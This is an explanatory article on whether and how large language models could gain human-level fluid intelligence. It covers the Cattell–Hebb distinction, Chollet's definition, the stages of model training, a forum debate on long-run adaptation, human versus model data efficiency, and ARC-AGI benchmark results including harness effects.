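# Where human-level fluid intelligence could come from in AI training

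## What is fluid intelligence, and how are language models trained?

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without a learned method. Psychologists contrast it with crystallized intelligence, the ability to use knowledge and skills already learned. Both terms come from the testing of human adults in the 1940s, but AI researchers now apply them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models have a great deal of crystallized intelligence, but researchers disagree about how much fluid intelligence they have. They also disagree about where a human level of it would come from, since the models learn mostly by predicting text and practising short tasks. Some researchers expect current training methods to produce it. Others think it will require an undiscovered method, which might come from automated AI research, in which AI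 systems propose, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI.

### The psychologists' distinction

The distinction grew out of a problem with intelligence tests. In the late 1930s, the psychologist Donald Hebb tested patients in Montreal whose surgeons had removed brain tissue to treat epilepsy. One 27-year-old man lost both frontal lobes, yet his score on the Stanford-Binet, a standard IQ test of the day, rose from 83 before the operation to 94 after it. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, recounts how Hebb and the surgeon Wilder Penfield concluded that the tests didn't measure whatever the operation had damaged. They suspected that the loss would show in other ways, such as how a patient copes with a drastic change of surroundings. Hebb later distinguished the power of reasoning, which he called intelligence A, from skill gained through experience, which he called intelligence B.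 He argued that producing a better response for the first time may take intellectual power, but that continuing to produce it doesn't necessarily.

Raymond Cattell, a psychologist who wanted a test that schooling and culture could not distort, adopted the idea and renamed it. (Brown bases this on the two men's letters to each other.) In Cattell's 1943 paper, fluid ability is a purely general ability to perceive relations between things, new or old. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". Fluid ability originally formed those habits, but they no longer require fresh insight. According to *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024), the definitions have barely changed since. Psychologists usually test fluid intelligence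 with puzzles in which the test-taker has to find the rule behind a pattern of figures and complete it. They usually test crystallized intelligence with factual questions.

Cattell also proposed the investment theory, which describes how fluid ability produces crystallized intelligence. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* summarises his view that babies are born with fluid ability and form crystallized intelligence by using it on the world. In this theory, a person's crystallized intelligence at any age is the result of years of applying fluid ability to learning, together with the time, interest and memory that went into it. The theory would explain why people who do well on tests of one tend to do well on tests of the other.

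The evidence for the investment theory is mixed. *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling* interprets the large studies of school performance as clear support for the idea that fluid intelligence explains how much pupils gain over time. But when Scherrer and colleagues tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart, the pupils who started with higher fluid intelligence did not show reliably larger gains in crystallized intelligence. They also reviewed earlier studies that followed young people over time. Most of those that tested this link had found it, and one had found the reverse. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* describes a rival account, the mutualism model, in which basic abilities help each other grow instead of one ability driving the growth of the others. A one-year study of 341 pupils can't settle the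 matter, and the investment theory is best treated as a plausible but possibly incomplete account of human development.

*Crystallized and fluid intelligence* (Ghisletta and Lecerf, 2018) reports another objection, that fluid intelligence scores are statistically very hard to distinguish from a single general factor of intelligence, and that crystallized abilities add little to explaining how people differ. This may be true of people. Nobody has the time or memory to learn everything, so a person who knows a lot is probably also quick with new problems. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that AI systems don't have this limit. A language model can train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its knowledge is a much poorer guide to its fluid intelligence.

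John Horn, Cattell's former student, helped develop the theory. A puzzle from Horn (1967), in *Intelligence*, shows how both abilities can be used on the same question. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg, and each of these wears one shoe. Half of the rest go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing?

Someone who remembers school algebra calls the number of one-legged patients *x*, and these patients wear *x* shoes. Half of the other 100 − *x* patients wear two shoes each, which adds 100 − *x* shoes, so the total is *x* + (100 − *x*) = 100. Horn's other solver, a boy too young for algebra, sees that if half of the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, they average one shoe each. The one-legged patients also wear one shoe each, so the 100 patients must wear 100 shoes.

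Both solutions draw on both crystallized and fluid intelligence. The algebra student still has to notice that the story can be written as an equation, and the boy relies on arithmetic he was taught. It makes more sense to treat the two kinds of intelligence as ends of a scale. At one end, the solver follows a rehearsed procedure or recalls an answer, as a person who saw the puzzle last week can just recall 100. Towards the other end, the solver has to invent more of the method on the spot. Where a solution falls on the scale depends as much on the solver's history as on the problem, and it can't be determined from the answer alone.

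### Chollet's definition

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes how a system acquired its skills part of the definition of intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks. No one is born knowing chess, for example, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it. A strong chess program is no evidence of such an ability, because its developers can "buy" skill, in Chollet's phrase, by writing the knowledge in by hand or supplying as much practice as they like.

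So he defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (what it knows before it starts), its experience (the practice it gets) and how hard it is to generalise from the situations it practised on to the ones it has to handle. Suppose two systems start with the same priors and each practises an unfamiliar game for ten hours. The one that plays better afterwards is the more intelligent of the two, even if a third system plays better than both after ten thousand hours.

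Chollet also ranks systems by the range of situations they can handle. An image classifier that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs handles new cases of a known task. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would handle situations its makers had not foreseen, within one broad area of activity. A still more general system could handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has encountered. In 2019 Chollet counted humans, and possibly other intelligent species, as the only examples of such systems.

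Chollet's definition is broader than the psychologists' fluid intelligence. It includes memory and inborn learning strategies as well as reasoning, so it covers the whole process of going from first seeing a task to doing it competently. A figure puzzle tests only a few minutes of that process. His definition also treats intelligence as a rate, so it takes practice into account, whereas a psychologist's test scores performance and relies on the test-taker not having practised. Ordinary intelligence tests include crystallized abilities such as reading, but Chollet would leave these out of tests for AI because he thinks a system that learns efficiently should pick them up easily.

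Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one, and not everyone accepts it as a full account. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical worry about the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which Chollet based on his definition. These are collections of abstract puzzles that people find easy and that are meant to resist memorization, and they might end up measuring aptitude for that class of puzzle. That worry applies to the puzzles, and it is still useful to ask how much practice a skill took, whatever the test. The related quantity in machine learning is sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience.

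### Short-run and long-run adaptation

Greenblatt divides fluid intelligence into two kinds by timescale because, he argues, AI systems may be better at learning efficiently over one timescale than over the other. Short-run adaptation is fluid intelligence within one problem or session, over minutes or hours. Long-run adaptation is learning over days or longer in which later understanding builds on earlier understanding.

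A programmer who has just joined a company uses short-run adaptation when she fixes a bug in unfamiliar code by reading the code around it and trying things. Three months later, she knows which components tend to break together and which pages of the documentation are wrong, and she has ideas for a redesign that depend on what she has learned since she joined. Greenblatt treats this longer process as more or less a matter of sample efficiency, and he thinks current AI systems are relatively stronger at short-run adaptation.

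AI researchers often describe a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A long task doesn't always require long-run adaptation. Translating a thousand routine business letters takes a person weeks, yet the translator could do the last letter about as well if she had started with it. But in a month of research on a question nobody understands, most of what the researcher needs in the fourth week is what she learned in the first three.

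### How training changes a model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may take several. To produce a sentence, software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

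In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network's weights start out random. The developer feeds the network trillions of tokens of text from the web, books and computer code, and at each position a program compares the network's prediction with the actual next token. If the network gave that token a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which with natural logarithms is about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2 and about 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. Gradient descent then calculates which direction to adjust each weight to lower the penalty, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions.

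The finished model is the sum of those movements. It doesn't keep a copy of its training text, although it can reproduce some passages, especially ones that appeared often. Everything it has learned, from the date of a battle to a style of proof, is stored in the same set of numbers. Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which means training a model to reproduce recorded behaviour, in this case people's writing.

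A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so a question may get it to produce five more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples, typically a much smaller collection of requests paired with good responses that people or other models have written. The penalty and the weight changes work as before, and this too is imitation. The lasting effect is on how the model responds: it now tends to answer the question and follow the instruction. (Many developers also train on people's judgements of which of two responses is better.)

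The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model by trial and error on tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. An episode is one complete attempt, from the start of the task to the reward.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two reach the right answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. In one common version of the method, the training program subtracts that average from each attempt's reward, which gives +0.75 to each success and −0.25 to each failure. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. Nobody has to show the model a solution. But if all eight attempts fail, they all score 0 and the problem doesn't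 change the weights. An attempt may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning, including false starts, but its only lasting effect is a small change in which tokens the model is likely to produce in the future.

In practice, developers mix and repeat these stages. Eventually training stops, and the company releases the model with its weights fixed. After that, a conversation ordinarily changes only the model's input. The context window is the text a model can read at one time, including its own notes and reasoning. If a user pastes in the grammar and a word list of an invented language, a good model may be able to translate sentences into it. This is in-context learning, which means improvement from information in the context window while the weights stay fixed.

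The network is unchanged when a session ends. Many products save the model's notes in a file and put them back into the context window next time. The company may also gather conversations and train a later version of the model on them. Continual learning means acquiring lasting new knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones. Neither method achieves this, because notes carry over only what was written down, and the later version is trained only after the conversations are over.

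Chollet distinguishes an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, a frozen version of what the system can do at a task. In his example of a network that plays a game, the training algorithm belongs to the intelligent system, and the finished network is the skill program. By analogy, a language model with fixed weights is a skill program, and the training process was the learner. But Chollet allows a skill program to have a working memory and to adapt to new situations within its task, and the context window gives a language model something similar. A network with fixed weights could therefore, in principle, be good at learning. Meta-learning is training that produces a way of learning new tasks. A model trained this way would have two sample efficiencies, one for the training that set its weights and one for its use of new information in its context window,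 and the second could be good even if the first were terrible.

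## Why might current training offer no route to human-level fluid intelligence?

In a short 2026 forum post, Greenblatt wrote that current language models aren't yet very smart but make up for it with very broad knowledge and rules of thumb that mostly work within one domain. They therefore have high crystallized intelligence and lower fluid intelligence. He thinks this may be the largest single difference between models and people, though it doesn't explain everything, and that it leads people to overestimate the models. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, another 2026 post, proposes a similar hypothesis and gives an example. Two years earlier, its author had expected that a model with a human-level score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks. Models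 now do very well on the SAT but are still mediocre at many other tasks.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, replied that the training data offer a simpler explanation. A new network is a random jumble of neurons, much like the brain of a human fetus. It predicts the next token of internet text about ten trillion times, then makes about ten million attempts at solving a puzzle, fixing a bug or answering a question. After that, someone asks it to rebuild a video game from scratch or do original research. To succeed, it would have to learn and adapt over several days, which it has never had to do before. The longest tasks in its training were shorter and not very varied.

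Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who thinks forecasts of very powerful AI within a few years are overconfident, agreed that models seem to have more crystallized than fluid intelligence, but was confused about "where the fluidity ever comes from". Greenblatt expects automated AI research to find a route to fluid intelligence if nothing else does. Benson-Tilsen asked why AIs that still relied mostly on crystallized intelligence would be able to find one. In his view, models got their abilities from text that people used general intelligence to write, and a fairly obvious training method turned out to be surprisingly good at extracting skills from it. If so, the success of language models is little evidence that anyone knows how to build the kind of intelligence that produced the text.

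### The objection in premises

Nobody in the exchange wrote the objection out as a formal argument. Assembled from the comments, it goes like this:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token of recorded text and for completing short tasks with checkable results. (Empirical.)
2. Neither of these requires long-run adaptation, the kind of learning that builds up over days. (Empirical.)
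3. If training never requires an ability, a model can have it only if the ability came built in or carries over from abilities that training does require. (Conceptual.)
4. Nothing built into a language model before training supplies long-run adaptation. (Empirical.)
5. Long-run adaptation doesn't carry over from predicting text and practising short tasks, at least not to a human level. (Empirical.)
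6. So current training offers no route to human-level long-run adaptation. (Conclusion.)

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it applies only to current training. Developers could make the second premise false by giving models tasks that last for days. That premise may also be weaker than it looks, because a lot of text comes from people who were learning over months, and predicting that text well might require some model of how they learned. The fourth premise seems mostly true of language models, since their weights start out random, although people choose the architecture. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise.

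*The data black hole at the center of AI*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives some evidence that current training offers no such route. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on expert work for training models in particular skills. Patel points to job listings for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce example answers, explain their reasoning and write marking schemes. A student might also do a textbook problem only once or twice, while a model attempts it hundreds or thousands of times. If learning several hundred skills had taught models to pick up the next one quickly, companies wouldn't need to pay for so much practice. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who took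 the effort that goes into this data as a sign that models still lack "the critical core of learning".

Spending on expert data is some evidence that models generalise poorly, but a company might buy this data even if its models generalised fairly well. Customers pay for reliable work, and going from adequate to reliable could take many examples.

One commenter in the thread argued that reinforcement learning on short tasks should carry over somewhat to long ones, because it encourages a model to break problems into parts, check its work and recognise which of its skills are reliable. These habits help even more on long tasks. Suppose a task fails if any one step fails. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% lifts the completion rate of a five-step task from about 77% to 95%, and that of a fifty-step task from about 8% to about 61%. A model could therefore get much better at long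 tasks without ever practising one. But the calculation assumes that step 40 is no harder than step 1 for a worker who has learned nothing in between. This is roughly true of translating a thousand business letters, but not of a month of research. So a model's time horizon could grow a lot while its ability to adapt over a long task stayed weak.

Another commenter argued that sceptics have called many weaknesses of language models fundamental, that larger models and reinforcement learning then removed them, and that there was no clear reason to expect this one to be different. Benson-Tilsen again answered that the abilities came from the data. It's hard to choose between these readings by looking at past successes, because most of them were in areas with plenty of text or with answers that a program could check. A better test would be a case where the learner has to go beyond what it has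 been given, such as this one from the thread. Adults who share no language sometimes develop a pidgin, a simplified second language, and children who grow up with it as their native language turn it into a creole, which is a full language. A further commenter doubted that anyone could easily train a model to do this, since it's unclear what to reward and there probably isn't much data on it.

Not everyone who takes the objection seriously expects it to hold. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* gives about a 20% chance that weak fluid intelligence seriously slows AI progress, and notes that models seem to be improving in many areas at once, which probably reflects some general skill. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance that AGI still needs one or two big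 ideas at roughly 50%.

### Do people learn long projects by practising them?

Greenblatt only partly agreed with the explanation from training data. He imagined people trained only on hard, varied school projects of about eight hours each, and thought they would be pretty likely to succeed at a project lasting a year. He expected them to struggle at first, then learn how to do it from experience during the project. At the very least, he said, people need only a tiny number of long examples.

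Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that people who do research well have usually done at least a few projects of similar length before. When he taught philosophy to undergraduates as a graduate student, he thought they struggled partly because they had only written short essays in a three-paragraph style, and never a long piece that needed serious reading and thought. He accepted that people need only a few examples to become decent at something, but he attributed this to their general efficiency with data, not to anything specific to long tasks.

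Neither Kokotajlo nor Greenblatt had more than informal evidence. The students' difficulties suggest that experience of long projects helps, but they don't show that it's necessary. Doctoral research is a problem for Kokotajlo's side, because it takes years and most people who finish a doctorate had never done a research project nearly as long before, although their supervisors had. The weakness of Greenblatt's thought experiment is that the people in it don't exist. A child who has only done short school projects has also spent years learning a language, getting to know a family and finding out what she is good at. In all of these, later understanding builds on earlier understanding, even though they don't look like projects. By the age of ten, everyone has had a lot of practice at long-run adaptation, whereas a language model with fixed weights has had none.

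Greenblatt pointed out that a person on a long, unfamiliar project can learn from the project itself. A model could in principle do the same, but its sample efficiency is too poor for this to work. Kokotajlo ended up close to this view, agreeing that efficient learning over a long task seems to be a real difference between people and AI systems.

The objection that models never practised such projects explains their failure only if they need a lot of practice to learn. A person who had never run a year-long project could make up the gap in the first few weeks. So the explanation based on training data depends on the low sample efficiency it was meant to replace. The two explanations still suggest different remedies. If models mainly lack practice, longer and more varied tasks should help, and developers already know how to make tasks longer. If models mainly lack efficiency, longer tasks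 will teach them those tasks, but the next unfamiliar project will be about as hard as before. A third participant suggested that reinforcement learning might be efficient enough if software could automatically turn each new problem into practice tasks and train the model on them, but considered this out of reach for now.

### What did evolution supply?

Another commenter in the thread replied that a human life doesn't contain enough long projects to teach anyone to do them either, and thought that evolution made up the difference. Human evolutionary history contains enormous numbers of lives in which pursuing a goal over a long time was an advantage, so people start with an instinctive grasp of how to do it, which their later training builds on. Language models have to learn the same thing from short tasks and from text that contains few good examples of it.

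If this is right, people are no longer a counterexample to the idea that abilities come from training. Someone who goes from eight-hour projects to a year-long one is using an ability that came from natural selection acting on whole lifetimes. But the reply also strengthens the objection to current AI training, because it implies that people have something built in that language models lack. According to Transformer, scaling sceptics generally believe that evolution gave human minds some basic ingredient of intelligence that training a model on text can't recreate.

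It's less clear what the ingredient is. Some people treat evolution as the human equivalent of pretraining and say a model's trillions of tokens should be compared with the whole history of life, but the genome is too small to hold the result. Patel gives its size as 3 gigabytes, and *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College computer science site, gives about 700 megabytes. The difference is probably just the encoding. Each of the genome's roughly three billion letters has four possible values, so it takes two bits if stored compactly and eight if given its own byte. Both figures are tiny compared with the terabytes of weights in a frontier model, and the genome has to describe the rest of the body too. The Wellesley essay adds that genes don't vary with the language a person speaks, so any inborn knowledge of language would have to suit every language.

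Evolution therefore can't have stored anything like a set of trained weights, but it could have found a good way of learning. Patel suggests that it set the hyperparameters (choices such as how much each experience changes the network) and the loss functions (the penalties that learning tries to reduce). He credits Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, with the view that the loss functions mattered more. Inborn biases could also help. Transformer mentions that babies a few minutes old prefer blobs arranged like a face to other abstract patterns. A preference like this might take up very little of the genome and greatly reduce the experience a baby needs, by drawing its attention to the people it needs to learn from. Marblestone told the magazine that humans' advantage in learning might be limited to what is relevant in the human world.

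Evolution is also encouraging for AI in two ways. First, it selected for survival and reproduction, and it produced general learners because learning helped with those. So a process can create an ability to learn without aiming at it, as long as the ability improves whatever the process rewards. It's an open question whether predicting text and practising short tasks reward it enough. Second, the genome is small. If the missing ingredient fits in less than a gigabyte, it may be a fairly compact set of design choices that people could in principle write down, though finding them may not be easy.

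### How much data do people and models use?

The claim that people learn more efficiently than AI models rests partly on how much language each receives. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates an upper limit for a young child. By age four, when children can already talk, a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard about 105 million words. The essay's author, a parent of two, thinks the true figure is at least ten and perhaps a hundred times lower. Patel assumes that people hear or see about 2,000 words an hour, which gives about 200 million tokens from birth to adulthood. He estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human total, and 200 trillion is a million times.

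Driving shows a similar gap, though the numbers are less reliable. The Transformer journalist had to log 50 supervised hours to be eligible for a Florida licence, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the learner's 50 hours come to 1,500 miles, so the fleet has had over 130,000 times as much practice on real roads alone. But a teenager has also spent sixteen years watching how objects and people move. If all those waking hours count as preparation, the gap falls to about 70 times. Patel includes those years and still finds a gap of at least 1,000 to 10,000 times, which is only plausible if the simulated miles count too. Waymo's total mileage may also be more than its cars needed to learn to drive.

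The same problem comes up with language, since children also see, hear and touch things. One way to count this experience is in raw bits. At a million bits a second, thirty years comes to about 10¹⁵ bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so this equals roughly 60 trillion tokens, and by this count the human advantage disappears.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern calls the raw count of sensory bits meaningless because most sensory input is redundant. Someone sitting in a room looking at a screen receives a great many bits and learns almost nothing from most of them. Attempts to measure the information in an image usually arrive at the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel allows tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses up to adulthood, which would still mean that models use between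 a hundred and ten thousand times as much. Both writers also point out that people who are blind or deaf often have normal general intelligence despite the missing input. Blindness is the more convincing example. Patel claims that deaf people take in much less language, but this is doubtful for those who sign, because signing is also language.

Could bigger models close the gap? Larger networks do learn more from each example, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, against roughly 5 trillion weights in a frontier model by Patel's estimate. He answers with a formula from the "Chinchilla" paper, in which DeepMind researchers measured how a model's prediction penalty *L* depends on its number of weights *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

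*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*E*, *A* and *B* are constants, and the fitted exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. The two fractions are separate, so making the model infinitely large removes the first and leaves the second unchanged. In a model that balances size and data to make the best use of its computing power, the first fraction is β/α, or about 0.82, times the second. Removing it lets the second grow to 1.82 times its old value before the total penalty returns to its original level. Since the second fraction shrinks only as the 0.28th power of the data, the developer can then cut the data by a factor of 1.82 to the power 1/0.28, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Matching people would take a factor of thousands to millions, so he concludes that humans are on a different curve altogether. The calculation is sound for networks trained in the ordinary way, but the formula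 doesn't describe all possible learners.

### Why might people need less?

Gwern considers several other explanations and finds none satisfactory. Children can choose what to learn about, which could in theory save an enormous amount of data, but they watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random. They also have bodies, but training on robot data has so far done nothing for models' other abilities, while robots have benefited a great deal from models trained on text.

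Biological neurons may be a better design than artificial ones. Gwern thinks this was highly plausible until recently. But researchers have proposed many brain-like learning rules over the decades, and none has beaten backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each weight contributed to an error. The human brain also looks increasingly like a scaled-up primate brain, with no obvious special part. The failure to find a better learning rule is weak evidence, though, because the brain may use one that researchers haven't discovered.

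Gwern's own proposal, which he labels speculative, is that people generalise well because their brains are enormous relative to the data they learn from. He would train a network with trillions of weights on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, changing the weights by unusually large amounts at each step. The large changes would keep pushing the network away from solutions that depend on memorising examples, until it reached one that generalises. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and remember little of what it read. People also forget most of their childhood and can't memorise a page of text without effort, while a current model can sometimes memorise one after a single reading. If the proposal works, the Chinchilla formula would be a poor guide to what large networks can do with little data.

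Gwern also judges networks to be roughly as good at learning as people or animals in narrower comparisons, where both learn the same thing from similar amounts of data. This is hard to explain if networks are just bad at learning. His examples include models that learn an unknown language from a book and models trained on about as much text as a child encounters. He also compares the number of games AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, played against itself with the number human professionals have ever played.

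A frontier model learns far more than any person does, which may partly explain why it needs so much more data. Someone who has heard 200 million words doesn't know the case law of forty countries, so dividing the model's word count by the person's overstates the difference in efficiency. Patel's better evidence is how much teaching each additional skill takes. An educated programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas a model that has already read most of the internet still seems to need hundreds of experts to learn a new skill. Both learners start with an education, so neither evolution nor the size of the pretraining data can explain this difference. However, the comparison only covers learning through changes to a model's weights, and a model may learn much better from a book in its context window.

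## How well do current models adapt to unfamiliar tasks?

Researchers can test a model's fluid intelligence by giving it a problem with an unfamiliar rule and seeing whether it works out the rule within its context window. The best-known tests are the three ARC-AGI benchmarks. Chollet published the first in 2019 with his definition of intelligence. The best model scores rose from 3% to 85% on the second version and, in about six months, from under 1% to nearly full marks on the third. Researchers still disagree about how much fluid intelligence these gains required, because the models may have been trained on similar puzzles.

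### Puzzles with a hidden rule

In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and solving it takes only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist. A person sees colours, while a model usually gets the grids as numbers. In this small made-up puzzle, 0 is an empty cell, 3 is green and 6 is magenta:

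```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
0 3 0     0 0 0       6 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 3     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0       3 0 0  →  6 0 0       0 6 0  →  ? ? ?
6 0 0     6 3 0       0 0 0     3 0 0       0 0 6     ? ? ?
```

In both examples, coloured cells fall until they land on the floor or on another cell. In the first, the green cell moves down two rows and the magenta cell stays where it is. In the second, the green cell moves down only one row, and the magenta cell also moves and ends up in the middle row. This rules out simpler rules, such as green cells always moving down two rows or every cell going to the bottom row. In the test grid, the middle magenta cell drops to the floor and the green cell lands on top of the other magenta cell, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 0 0 3 and 0 6 6.

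ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025 with the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules. In one example from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each one into the matching hole. In other puzzles, something in the grid changes how the rule applies, as if a blue cell in the corner of the falling puzzle made everything fall upwards. The benchmark's designers wanted puzzles that a computer couldn't solve by brute force. In a 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1, the entrants together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly with programs that searched through combinations of simple operations.

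For several years, making language models larger barely helped. Developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC-AGI-1 score by any method rose from 20% to about 34%. The big gains came from systems that adapted during the test, either by training briefly on the examples in each puzzle or by reasoning at length before answering. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the benchmarks. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the o3 result as the point when language models began to show some fluid intelligence. The paper also reports that models that answer without reasoning still do badly on ARC-AGI-1.

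On ARC-AGI-2, the released version of o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, which Chollet and colleagues treated as no better than noise. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, later reported 85% for Google's Gemini Deep Think.

The human score is harder to determine. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person in 90-minute sessions, paying them $115 to $150 plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Participants solved 62% of the test grids, spending a median of 2.3 minutes on each. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts.

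The 100% human score on ARC Prize's leaderboard means that a panel of people could solve every puzzle between them. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the average person scores about 53% on the puzzles used to rank models. This estimate comes from a chart showing that about 4.8 people solved each puzzle, out of nine or ten who tried. eWeek reported ARC Prize's own average as 60%. The post adds that participants had a reason to skip hard puzzles, since their time was fixed and every solution paid the same. Even allowing for this, a model that scores 85% is well ahead of the average participant.

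### Learning a game by playing it

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of 135 small games in which the player has to find the evidence by acting, rather than getting it all at once as in a grid puzzle. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The model is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but it isn't told the controls or how to win.

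In one public game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to recreate a pattern shown in the corner. A newcomer might press each key, notice that one rotates the bucket and another dips it, and only then suspect that the goal is to match the pattern. The first level of every game is deliberately easy. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced, so a player who won the first level by luck will probably get stuck on the second.

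ARC-AGI-3 also measures how much experience the player needs, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence. If *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person took on a level and *a* is the number the model took, the model's score for the level is roughly

(*h* / *a*)²

with a cap a little above 100%. A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 would get 1%. In practice, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the total. Squaring makes inefficient play look very bad, and a score of 1% doesn't mean that the model understood 1% of the game. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action.

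The foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game and no training. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games again refers to what a panel can do together. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another.

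When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best model score, at 0.50%. Two months later, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their replays to find out why. In the most common failure, a model noticed what a key did but didn't work out how that fitted into the game. The models also kept mistaking the games for ones in their training data. For example, GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were the arcade game Breakout. Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what a click did, then got stuck on the second, which required understanding it correctly.

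In these failures, the models seem to have used crystallized intelligence in place of fluid intelligence. They relied on a familiar game even when the evidence on the screen was against it.

By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported 62.7% for Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, in September with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own memory features. With OpenAI's features, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected efficiency to go on separating people from AI even after models could finish the games. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite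 goals. (OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, considers smart but a step back in many forms of usefulness.)

### What the harness changes

The same model scored both 62.7% and 99.9% because the harness differed. A harness is the software around a model that selects what goes into its context window each turn and carries out its actions.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the standard harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol. Models like Sol reason privately before each reply. The harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 frames, while one level of a public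 game takes a typical person about 50 actions.

OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the private reasoning and had the model summarise the history when it got too long (compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output as before. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

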